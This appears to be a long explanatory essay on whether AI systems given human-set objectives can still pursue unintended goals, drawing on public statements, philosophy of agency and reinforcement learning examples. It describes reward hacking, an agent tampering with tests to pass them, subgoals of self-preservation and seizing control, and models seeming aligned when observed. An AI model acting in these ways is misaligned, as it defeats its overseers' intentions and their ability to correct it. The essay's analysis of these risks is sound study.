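# Can an AI System That Never Sets Its Own Objective Still Pursue Unintended Goals?

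## The claim that AI is safe while people set its objective

The objective of an AI system is the target that people give it, such as a score that training increases or an instruction that someone types when the system runs. Chess programs, recommendation feeds and chatbots all have such objectives, and the definition of AI in United States law refers to human-defined objectives. Several prominent people warn that the danger begins when a system sets its own objectives. Their warning suggests that people stay in control as long as they choose the objective. Whether that is true depends on what it would mean for a system to set its own objective, and on whether a system that never does so can still end up pursuing something nobody wanted.

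### Who draws the line

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the clearest version of this claim on BBC radio in December 2025. Shehadi reported in *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI* that he described AI designed to "self-improve, set its own goals, operate with complete autonomy", and said that these three capabilities together looked to him like something humans could not control. He did not say which of the three would make AI uncontrollable, or whether one alone would be enough.

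Suleyman's other statements emphasise different risks. Speaking to the American radio programme Marketplace (2023), he singled out self-improvement, saying that an AI with the power to modify its own code takes the human out of the loop. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) asked for "real restrictions on autonomy" and did not mention goal-setting. By September 2026, news reports of his views mentioned goal-setting again, alongside money and assets. The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026) described his worry as an AI that can set its own goals, earn its own money and own its own assets. Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026) described it as an AI "given its own objectives and resources". The difference matters because if somebody gives an AI its objectives, a person has still chosen them.

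The Eastern Eye wording better fits Suleyman's view of AI, which is that it has no internal motivations and only performs the tasks humans assign. In the same week, he attacked the AI company Anthropic, saying that it trains its model Claude to expect that "it may be conscious and deserving of independent agency" (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). On this account, a machine would acquire a goal of its own through its developers' training choices, which is also how developers give it the goals they want.

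In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, dismissed fears of computers run amok as the stuff of movies (Fortune, 2016). In December 2024 he told ABC News that there would soon be "computers running on their own, deciding what they want to do", as quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*. The Hill's *Former Google CEO* paraphrased this as computers defining their own objectives. But Schmidt's test for when to think about unplugging a system is whether it can improve itself. And his account of how that point is reached, in the version quoted in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024), begins with a person giving the computer a very broad objective, "Learn everything and do everything".

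Self-improvement and goal-setting are separate abilities, though these warnings often mention them together. A system could rewrite its own code to do its assigned job better while the job stays the same. It could also take up new tasks without changing its code. According to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), the British politician Andy Burnham had recursive self-improvement in mind when he gave that warning in December 2026.

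### The sceptics' argument and Hinton's reply

People who think fears of AI are overblown also rely on the distinction between pursuing an objective and setting one. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the ends come from elsewhere. In his view, humans are both clever and inclined to dominate because natural selection gave them both traits, but a machine could have the cleverness alone. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in *Scientific American* in 2019 that survival instincts are a product of evolution, so machines, which did not evolve, will lack them unless engineers build them in.

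Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, updated the argument in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026. He wrote that computers have no intentions or goals apart from their instructions, and that a superintelligent one would sit and wait for input. In his view, an AI that improved itself could only get better at carrying out the goals people had set. Anything else it did would be a "bug", which he distinguishes from a machine developing its own goals. Kaplan expects people to misuse AI and wants it regulated, but he blames the harm on whoever gave the instructions.

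The evolutionary argument seems right as a reply to the film plot in which a machine becomes ambitious because it has grown clever, but it doesn't rule out engineers building in a drive by accident. The phrase "unless engineers build them in" suggests that engineers would always do this deliberately. Natural selection gave animals drives without a plan, by keeping whatever worked. Training a neural network also keeps whatever works, so it might produce a drive that the engineers didn't intend.

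Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, starts from nearly the same premise as Kaplan but reaches a different conclusion. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes a September 2026 interview with the *Atlantic* in which he said of current systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." Hinton sees this as the problem. He imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they would have a better world to live in, and that they probably didn't mean for it to get rid of them.

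Hinton puts little weight on the second half of the carbon dioxide thought experiment, which seems to support optimism because a more intelligent system better understands what people meant. That understanding helps only if the system also acts on it, and he thinks greater intelligence might make people safer if the system's main concern were human well-being, which at present it is not. He also worries about subgoals, the intermediate targets that a system adopts because they help with the main one. A system might keep itself running so that it can finish its assignment, or take control away from people because having control helps it get things done. It could do either without being given a malicious order or choosing its own final goal.

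Kaplan and Hinton therefore agree on where the objective comes from but disagree on whether that is reassuring. Each cites the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as support for his view. An ordinary bug makes a program crash or print a wrong number. Hinton describes a program that skilfully pursues the wrong outcome and gets around obstacles, including people, which is no less dangerous if we use Kaplan's word and call it a "bug".

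### Three claims in one

The idea that danger starts when AI sets its own objective runs together three claims:

- **The danger claim:** a system that sets its own objective is dangerous.
- **The safety claim:** a system that does not set its own objective is safe.
- **The detection claim:** people can tell which of these systems they are dealing with.

"Safe" here has a narrow meaning: a system whose objective was set by people will not competently pursue an outcome those people did not want. This doesn't rule out deliberate misuse, which everyone in this debate accepts can happen. If a criminal orders an attack and the machine carries it out, the machine has done what its user intended.

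Suleyman and Schmidt assert the danger claim, but the safety claim does not follow from it, just as the danger of drunk driving does not show that sober drivers never crash. Neither man states the safety claim outright, and Suleyman's company, Microsoft, acts as though it were doubtful. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) described the draft as a response to concerns that AI can go to dangerous lengths to accomplish a task, and a task is something that somebody assigned. Kaplan comes much closer to asserting the safety claim. Listeners would also naturally infer it when told that the trouble starts when AI sets its own goals.

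The safety claim and the detection claim matter more than the danger claim. If the danger claim were false, because some machines that choose their goals are harmless, the result would be some needless caution. If the safety claim is false, people who believe it will worry too little about the systems they already use, nearly all of which have objectives that people gave them. If the detection claim is false, a rule against systems that set their own objectives is hard to apply.

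Informed people also disagree about detection. Kaplan argues in *Persuasion* that inspection is easier than ever because anyone can click on a chatbot's "thinking" indicator and read its deliberations. An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field takes nearly the opposite view in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. The researcher writes that models now pick up so many cues about their situation that developers are losing the ability to learn how they would behave unobserved, and that models will "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not" ("aligned" roughly means pursuing what the developers intend). This is only one insider's forecast. But Kaplan's evidence is less direct than he suggests, because the deliberations on the screen are text the model produced, and training shapes that text as it does the rest of the model's output.

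### How people give a machine an objective

In ordinary software, a programmer writes down the steps. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) writes that AI systems learn how to reach a goal without anyone telling them how. He thinks this makes them powerful wherever people can clearly define the goal or a measure of success, but also means that nobody can reliably predict which actions a system will take.

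The standard way to train a machine towards a goal by trial and error is reinforcement learning. Take a cleaning robot. At each moment it is in some state $s$, which it knows through its camera, its bump sensors and its battery gauge. It takes an action $a$, such as driving forward or switching on the suction. A piece of software then issues a reward $r$, a single number that scores how things are going. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for a policy with a high expected total of reward,

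$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

The simplest training method lets the robot act, adds up the reward $G$ that followed each action, and nudges the network's internal numbers, its weights $\theta$, by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

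In words: make an action more likely in that state, in proportion to the reward that came after it. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. (In practice engineers first subtract an average from $G$, so that worse-than-usual results make an action rarer.)

People write the reward here but not the policy, which training produces. Training uses the reward only to update the policy. The robot's network takes in camera images and battery levels and doesn't need the reward as an input. Once training ends, the engineers can delete the reward software and the robot will drive around exactly as before, because its policy doesn't use the reward to choose actions.

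### Three things one might call the robot's goal

Suppose the company that makes the robot wants clean homes, which is the intended goal. No formula computes "clean home", so the engineers fit a dust sensor inside the robot's suction inlet and give one point of reward for every gram of dust the sensor registers. This reward rule is the given objective. Whatever the robot steers towards after training is the learned goal. All three may coincide, but this isn't guaranteed.

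A robot vacuum's given objective can differ from the goal people intended, and the behaviour it learns can differ from the given objective. Suppose the robot is rewarded for the dust its sensor registers. It might repeatedly tip its dust back onto the floor and vacuum it up again, which satisfies the given objective but leaves the home no cleaner. Or suppose that in every flat the engineers used for training, the dust collected under the windows. A policy that drives to the windows and vacuums there earned as much reward as one that looks for dust, so training favoured neither. A customer whose dust collects in the hallway may then own a robot that steers skilfully round the furniture to the window and vacuums a floor with hardly any dust on it. This robot misses even the given objective, because its sensor registers little dust and it earns almost no reward.

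The two problems also need different fixes. The engineers need a better reward to stop the robot from tipping out its dust. To get it away from the window, they need to train it in more varied flats, and a more careful reward would not help if the flats stayed the same. Nobody asked the robot to choose an objective in either case, yet in both it competently does something its makers did not want. If real systems behave like this, there is good reason to doubt that AI is safe while people set its objective.

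### Language models and agents

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude get their objectives in several stages. In pretraining, a network is trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training reduces a loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Developers mainly want the knowledge and skill that good prediction requires, rather than the predictions themselves.

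Next, developers train the model on examples of good answers, using the same loss. They then use reinforcement learning, where the state is now the text so far and the action is the next token. The reward often comes from human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its prediction is used as the reward. This predicted approval is a proxy for helpfulness, much as the dust reading is a proxy for a clean home. For mathematics and programming, developers can use a more reliable reward, such as whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests.

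To turn the model into an agent, developers place it in a loop. A surrounding program sends it a task and a list of tools, such as a browser and a command line. The model outputs a command, and the program runs it and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. A user may type one sentence, and the agent may take several hundred steps, nearly all of which the user neither wrote nor foresaw.

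People supplied the prediction loss, the raters' preferences, the tests and the typed instruction, but it is not obvious which of these is the agent's objective. People supplied them at different times and for different reasons, and they can conflict, as when the quickest way to pass a test is to tamper with it. Unlike the others, the instruction usually doesn't change the model's weights. The agent follows it only to the extent that earlier training taught it to follow instructions, so even when a user states a task perfectly, the result depends on what the model learned beforehand.

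## What it could mean to set one's own objective

People give a language-model agent several targets, and it is unclear which of them is its objective. It is also unclear what the agent would have to do to set its own. Philosophers have asked the same question about humans since antiquity, and some conclude that a person's choice of goals always rests on something they did not choose. If they are right, the warning about AI that sets its own goals must be about setting goals in a weaker sense, and the phrase has several weaker senses.

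### Why no agent sets all of its objectives

Take a student who decides to become a surgeon because she wants the career in which she can do the most good. She chose surgery, but she chose it by a standard, and we can ask where the standard came from. The argument generalises:

1. An agent that sets an objective, as opposed to finding that it already has one, prefers it to the alternatives on some basis.
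2. That basis is a standard, which ranks one candidate objective above another.
3. A standard that guides choices is itself an objective. The student who compares careers by the good they do is already trying to do good.
4. Either the agent set this standard, or the standard came from somewhere else, such as heredity, upbringing, training or chance.
5. If the agent set it, steps 1 to 4 apply to the standard too, and the agent needed an earlier standard to choose it by.
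6. No agent has completed an infinite series of such choices.
7. So every agent that sets objectives has at least one that it did not set.

Step 3 is the easiest to doubt. An architect's taste for symmetry guides what she draws, but she may not be trying to bring about symmetry. Dropping the step changes little, though, because the agent still relies on a standard it did not set, and that standard still determines which objectives it adopts.

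Aristotle came close to this argument's starting point in the *Nicomachean Ethics* when he wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and works out how to reach it. But Aristotle seems to be describing a single piece of deliberation, since a doctor who takes healing for granted at the bedside may have spent a year deciding whether to go into medicine.

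The infinite series comes from the philosopher Galen Strawson. In what he calls the Basic Argument, Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, starts from the claim that people act as they do because of how they are, mentally speaking. To be truly responsible for an action, a person would have to be responsible for being that way, and so would have to have chosen it. Choosing how to be takes principles of choice, such as preferences, values and ideals. Responsibility for those principles would take an earlier choice, made in the light of earlier principles, and so on without end. (He reports that only two of his students rejected the argument in fifteen years.)

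Strawson means a very strong kind of responsibility, the kind that would make it intelligible for someone to deserve heaven or hell. The regress about objectives needs only his steps about principles of choice, which don't depend on that kind of responsibility. Strawson allows that people can change themselves, but he denies that they can be the ultimate source of the change, because how they go about it depends on what they were already like.

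Two of the replies Strawson considers have counterparts in machines. The philosopher Robert Kane holds that people make themselves through efforts of will whose outcome nothing fully determines. Strawson answers that if the outcome is partly random, a person whose character turns out well is merely lucky. Letting a random number generator pick a machine's goals would likewise make them harder to predict without making them any more the machine's own. Another reply is that a person has a self, separate from their character, that decides how to respond to the character's inclinations. But that self also decides as it does because of the way it is, and adding a supervising module to an AI system raises the same question about the module.

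The regress rules out an agent that sets all its objectives, but not one that sets some of them, as the student did in deciding to become a surgeon. If "setting one's own objective" is to mark the point at which an AI system becomes dangerous, it has to mean something between setting all of them and setting any. No AI system will ever set everything, down to the last standard, so under that meaning none would count as dangerous. But if setting any objective is enough, a chess program does it whenever it tries to capture the opponent's queen.

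### Reasoning about ends

Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means rather than ends became a maxim about the limits of reason, like Hume's that reason is the slave of the passions. Garver notes in a review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* that together these maxims suggest nobody can reason about final goals. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai disagreed in his 1962 paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*. He argued that once an end is fixed and clear, finding the means is mostly calculation, and that people deliberate in earnest when their ends are vague or conflict.

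Some scholars think Aristotle would have agreed. At the close of his discussion in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes choice as concerned with "what brings about ends" (in one translation), which can include working out what the end consists of. Wiggins (1980) reads him along these lines in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*. A self-indulgent man's choices reveal his character because they show what he wrongly takes the human end to be.

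Henry Richardson (1994) gives the fullest modern account, arguing that we can determine our ends rationally. The central idea of his earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, is that a person should make a vague end more specific in whatever way best fits all of their other ends. Two parents might want to give their daughter a good childhood. They consider moving to the countryside, notice that this would take her away from her grandparents, and realise that growing up among family is part of what they meant by a good childhood. They have settled what their goal is, rather than finding a means to a fixed goal, and they did so without appealing to a higher one.

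This seems right as an account of how people reason, and it replaces the regress's single chain of standards with a web of ends that correct one another. But the regress's conclusion still holds, because the parents began with ends they had not chosen, and a couple who began with different ends would have reached a different result.

For AI, how goals are made specific may matter more than where they began. Eric Schmidt imagined a computer being instructed to learn everything and do everything. A person chose every word of that instruction, but a system would have to settle almost everything that matters to make it definite enough to act on, so it would be odd to say that the person had set the resulting objective.

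In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt focused less on where a desire comes from than on whether the person wants to act on it. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wishes it did not move him to act, while the other is glad of it and would try to renew it if it faded. Neither chose to be an addict, but the willing addict's desire is his own to the extent that he wants to act on it.

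Gary Watson objected in 1975 that the higher desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the person really wants. If it needs a still higher desire to back it, the regress returns. Frankfurt thought that a person can stop the regress by committing decisively to a desire. Whether or not that works, he identified a real sense in which a desire can be a person's own regardless of where it came from.

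### Four readings of the phrase

From these replies, we can separate four possible meanings of "sets its own objective". The table applies each to a soldier whose officer has ordered him to hold a bridge, and to a person with inborn hunger.

| Reading | Soldier ordered to hold a bridge | Person with inborn hunger |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin:** the goal arises in the system | No, the officer supplied it | Yes, in that nobody else supplied it |
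| **Selection:** the system picks the goal from a set of options | No, unless he volunteered for this task | No, she picks only what to eat |
| **Revision:** the system can change or drop the goal | Yes, at a price, by deserting or surrendering | Barely, since she can fast but will stay hungry |
| **Endorsement:** the system wants to have the goal | Yes if he believes in the war, no if he is a reluctant conscript | Usually, though a dieter may wish the hunger away |

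The readings lead to different answers in both cases. A patriotic soldier can wholly endorse a goal that came from someone else, while hunger comes from within but isn't chosen. It is also unclear what "arises in the system" means. Hunger arises inthe body, but it evolved by natural selection and the person did nothing to produce it. If the phrase means only that the goal is now somewhere inside the system, then it also covers goals that training puts inside a neural network.

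We can't tell from any of the four how hard or how well someone will pursue a goal. The conscript may hold the bridge as skilfully as the volunteer, particularly if he expects a court martial otherwise. A starving person can be extremely resourceful in finding food, though she never chose that goal.

Revision bears more directly on safety than the others do. A system that can revise its objective might abandon a good one, but a system that can't will keep pursuing a bad one, even if the people who gave it that objective by mistake want it to stop. Schmidt's phrase about computers "deciding what they want to do" sounds most like selection. Suleyman's "set its own goals" could mean either selection or origin, and different machines would count as dangerous under each reading.

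### Goals that somebody implanted

Philosophers have also imagined people whose goals come entirely from someone else. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann is exceptionally hard-working and came to value her work in the normal way, while Beth cares more about other things. Their dean, who wants more output, has brainwashers study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, reflects on this, and approves.

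In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for personal advantage. In the first, neuroscientists directly control Plum's reasoning. In the second, they only program him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, the cause is a strict upbringing in a selfish community, and in the fourth, it is ordinary physical causes in a deterministic world. In every case Plum deliberates, responds to reasons and endorses the desire he acts on. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case, that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible, and therefore that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible.

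Both philosophers designed these cases to test responsibility and autonomy. Mele thinks that Beth's history makes her less autonomous than Ann. Others reply that if two people are now alike in every relevant way, they are equally autonomous. But neither side thinks that Beth writes fewer papers than Ann, or that Ms White is safer because the neuroscientists chose Plum's goal for him. The source of a goal matters when we decide whom to blame, but it doesn't change how far the goal now guides what the person does.

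Mele and Pereboom's cases show only that an agent could, without contradiction, pursue with full skill a goal that came wholly from others. They are not evidence about machines. Mele and Pereboom stipulated that the implanted goals would work, because a failed implant would have no bearing on responsibility. Experiments are needed to find out whether training puts such goals into neural networks. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada asks whether an agent built on reinforcement learning could be an appropriate target of praise, blame or punishment. One could answer no and still have good reason to worry about what the agent will do.

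### What a given goal leaves open

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. The shopper's list expresses an intention because he is supposed to make the world match it, and Anscombe noted that this relation is the same whether he wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him.

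She also held that an action is intentional when a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it. If we ask a man why he is moving his arm, he may answer that he is working a pump. He is pumping to fill the house's water tank, and he is filling the tank because somebody has poisoned the water and he wants the people inside dead. The last answer in such a series might be that someone ordered him to kill them and left him to choose how.

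Michael Bratman explained how those earlier parts come about in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have limited time to think, so they commit themselves to partial plans and fill in the details later. Someone who decides in March to visit her sister in Lisbon in June has not yet decided when to fly or who will feed the cat. Having made the plan, she needs to settle these questions. The plan also rules out some options, such as agreeing to teach a course in June. And she tends to stick to it, because plans would be useless if people reconsidered them every morning.

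Each detail that she fills in is a new intention that nobody gave her. This would be true even if her mother had ordered her to go. An instruction is nearly always a partial plan, so any system that carries one out over many steps has to form subgoals that the instruction doesn't include. On the selection reading, such a system routinely sets some of its own objectives, and the person who gave the instruction sets only the final goal.

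The demand that plans be coherent also applies to bad plans. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) argues that intending an end does not by itself give a reason to take the means. If it did, people could create reasons to do something pointless or wicked just by deciding to do it. So an agent can be perfectly consistent in pursuing its goal even when there is no good reason to do what it does. A planner that reliably finds the means to its assigned goal will also find them when that goal is mistaken.

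### Autonomy in the computer science of the 1990s

Computer scientists faced the same problem when they began building software "agents" in the 1990s and had to define the word. Some of their definitions required little. Russell and Norvig's textbook defined an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. Randall Beer allowed for goals that were "internal or external". But Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, after reviewing the field, required an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda".

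The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi gave a more careful account in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). He separated executive autonomy, or freedom over the means, from motivational autonomy, or freedom over the goals. An agent with motivational autonomy has goals that don't come from anyone else's will, and it can decide between them when they conflict. It can also adopt another agent's goal, but only when it sees that doing so would serve a goal it already has. A shop assistant who fetches a customer's shoes because she wants to keep her job fits this description quite well.

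Executive autonomy is enough to produce Hinton's carbon dioxide accident. The system's only goal is the one it received, and all of the damage comes from its freedom to choose the means.

In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno use a mathematical specification language to define objects, agents and autonomous agents, each a special case of the one before. An object has features and can do things. An agent is an object with a goal. The goal may come from a user, so even a cup counts as an agent while somebody uses it to hold tea. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are standing preferences from which it generates goals. Greed, for example, might generate the goal of robbing a bank.

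The account is clear enough to build from, but the regress applies to it too. The agent generates its goals from its motivations, but somebody has to supply the motivations. Engineers who write a goal generator, the component that proposes goals for a machine to practise, also write or train the preferences it uses to choose them. A machine can therefore be fully autonomous in Luck and d'Inverno's sense even though people supply the motivations that generate its goals. So whether a machine sets its own objective depends partly on whether we look at its goals or at the motivations behind them.

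### The case that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own

All of this assumes that a machine can have goals. Philosophers of action mostly begin with adult humans, who have beliefs and intentions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *Agency* notes that beings incapable of intentional action also seem to exhibit genuine agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, adds that starting with intentional action makes these simpler forms hard to explain. One tradition in biology starts instead with the single cell, and it gives the most serious argument for sharply distinguishing organisms from machines.

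Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions for being an agent. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary. It must be an active source of its interactions with its environment. And it must regulate these interactions by its own norms, so that some outcomes count as failures for the system itself. A planet does not meet the third condition, because it cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

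Their examples show how the conditions work. A person with Parkinson's disease produces her own tremors, but they aren't actions because no norm of hers governs them. When a cat warms her kitten, the result is good by the kitten's norms, but the cat is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all the conditions. It continually rebuilds itself, including the membrane that separates it from the water. It also does the swimming, and if it swims the wrong way for long enough, it stops existing.

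This answers part of the regress, which allowed only two sources for a standard, the agent's own choice or something outside the agent. The bacterium did not choose staying alive as its standard, and nobody imposed it, because staying alive is just what being that kind of system involves. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) extends the idea from protocells, the chemical forerunners of living cells, to human autonomy.

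The makers of a robot vacuum decided which parts belong to it and what counts as doing well, and the vacuum is no worse off if the floor stays dirty. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only optimises a function someone else fixed is not a model of agency. They consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they suggest that a robot whose habits of behaviour sustained one another might qualify.

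Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that organisms set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an outside agent provides both an algorithm's target and the environment it runs in. He thinks the same is true of large language models, although it is harder to see because nobody wrote out their task in detail. He thinks such models will never set their own goals, and puts the chance of one achieving real agency, as opposed to imitating it, at almost infinitesimally small.

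Jaeger also accepts that algorithms can have purposes, can choose between tasks or objective functions without direct human involvement, and may outdo people at particular cognitive tasks. So even if a machine set its own objective on the selection reading, he would still deny that it had a goal of its own. He defends a version of the origin reading, in which the goal has to come from the system's own organisation.

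The sheepdog complicates this view. Its urge to herd came from outside agents with their own purposes, the generations of breeders who wanted dogs that herd, yet it is hard to deny that the dog now has that goal. Jaeger could reply that the dog also keeps itself alive, and that herding becomes its own goal by belonging to such a creature. That position is coherent, but it makes owning a goal depend more on what kind of thing has the goal than on where the goal came from.

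### Goals acquired by learning

Fred Dretske's account of agency does not mention self-maintenance. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains it with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings tasty food, so the bird learns to peck whenever the state occurs. The state now causes the pecking because it indicated pellets during learning. Dretske counts this as behaviour governed by thought. A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks temperature and causes a response, but a designer built in that connection and the thermostat never learned it.

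Dretske himself denied in 1993 that genuine intelligence could be artificial, because he held that nothing artificial is a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already written about learning in neural networks. Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's account is too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, passes Dretske's test because it learned to connect internal patterns with labels such as "panda". But it isn't trying to achieve anything, since the label it gives one picture has no effect on which picture it receives next.

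What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is learning that is sensitive to what its outputs lead to. Reinforcement learning has this feature, and a common method called Q-learning shows how. The system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

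where $R$ is the reward it just received, $s'$ is the new state, $a'$ is the best action there according to its current estimates, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

Suppose a cleaning robot stands at a closed door. Vacuuming where it stands earns 1 point. Opening the door earns nothing, but the room behind it holds 10 points' worth of dust. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and for simplicity the robot corrects the whole error at once. The first time it opens the door, the error is zero, so its estimate for opening the door stays at zero. Then it vacuums the room, and its estimate for vacuuming there rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$. The robot now values opening the door at 9 and vacuuming on the spot at 1, so it opens the door. It chooses this action because of what the action leads to, which is Butlin's mark of an agent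 with a goal.

On his account, whether a system is an agent depends on how it was trained. An agent remains an agent if engineers stop its learning after training. But if they trained a second network to copy its choices from a list of examples, the copy would not be an agent, even if it behaved identically. A language model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent either, because its predictions during training do not affect what it sees next. If developers then train the model by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, its outputs do affect what it sees next, and it seems to meet his conditions.

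Some machines may qualify for a more demanding status. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably count as acting for reasons. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, also requires coherence. An agent with several goals needs some way to stop its pursuit of one from undoing another, and this gets harder as the machinery for pursuing goals becomes more complex.

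The learning accounts show that a system can acquire a goal without keeping itself alive. They don't refute the biological view, because the two sides mean different things by "goal". Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a system has a goal only if something is at stake for it. Butlin holds that a history of learning that favoured certain results is enough to make later behaviour count as success or failure.

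### Whether safety depends on the answer

The dispute may have no answer that holds for every observer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) consider conditions for agency close to those of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that each depends on a prior choice by whoever applies it. That person has to decide where the system ends, which variables to treat as causes, what counts as adapting, and which goals are worth attributing. Without that last choice, a broken thermostat would have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees for ever, and a rock would have the goal of rolling downhill. They offer philosophical arguments and leave a formal proof for later. A defender of the biological view would answer that a bacterium maintains its membrane whether or not anyone observes it.

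The safety claim does not depend on whether a system's goals are its own. It concerns which outcomes the system competently pursues. On the biological view, a missile that locks onto the wrong aircraft has no goal of its own, but it will still follow that aircraft through every turn. Of Butlin's two networks, one is an agent and the other is a copy that isn't, but both would pose the same problem to anyone in their way.

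Butlin's sense of "goal" also differs from the one that matters for safety. In Butlin's sense, the robot vacuum that learned to drive to the window has the goal of collecting dust, because its history of reward fixes what counts as success. By that measure, the robot fails in a flat where the dust lies in the hall, but the customer needs to know where it will go.

Jaeger nevertheless concludes that discussion should centre on the dangers of today's narrow AI, not on the emergence of true agency, which he considers extremely unlikely. This follows only if a system needs true agency to pursue outcomes that people do not want. His comparison of organisms with algorithms does not establish that, and his concession that algorithms can have purposes and outperform people counts against it.

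The biological view has one practical implication, which concerns self-preservation. An organism works to stay in existence because of what it is. A machine without that basis would resist being switched off only if training had happened to instil the tendency or if staying on helped with some other goal. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on how people build and deploy the machine. Suleyman has reportedly worried about AI that earns its own money and owns assets. A system that had to earn enough to pay for its own computing, or else stop running, would come closer to the self-maintaining organisation that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde describe, even if a person had written all its instructions.

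## Machines built to choose their own goals

Engineers have built some machines to choose their own goals, whether or not those goals are really the machines' own. They usually do this to speed up learning, since a machine that picks its own exercises doesn't need people to plan them. In every case so far, people have still decided a good deal about what the machine picks.

### Rewards for prediction error

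Reinforcement learning works badly when reward is rare. A robot that earns a point only when it leaves a maze will wander about at random, earn nothing and learn nothing. One remedy is intrinsic motivation: a program inside the agent computes a reward, for example for novelty, and no outside task supplies it. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for what it could not yet predict. A second network predicts the agent's next observation, and the reward is the size of the error,

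$$r_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is what the agent observes next and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the prediction. Familiar places are predictable and earn little, so training pushes the policy towards unfamiliar ones.

Suppose the maze also contains a screen of random static with 100 pixels, each black (0) or white (1) with equal chance at every step. The best prediction for a pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. Each pixel therefore adds 0.25 to the reward, and the screen gives the agent 25 points per step indefinitely. A new corridor might give 40 points on the first visit, 20 on the second and 10 on the third, as the network learns what it looks like. Once the nearby corridors are familiar, the screen gives more reward than any of them, and the agent learns to stand in front of it.

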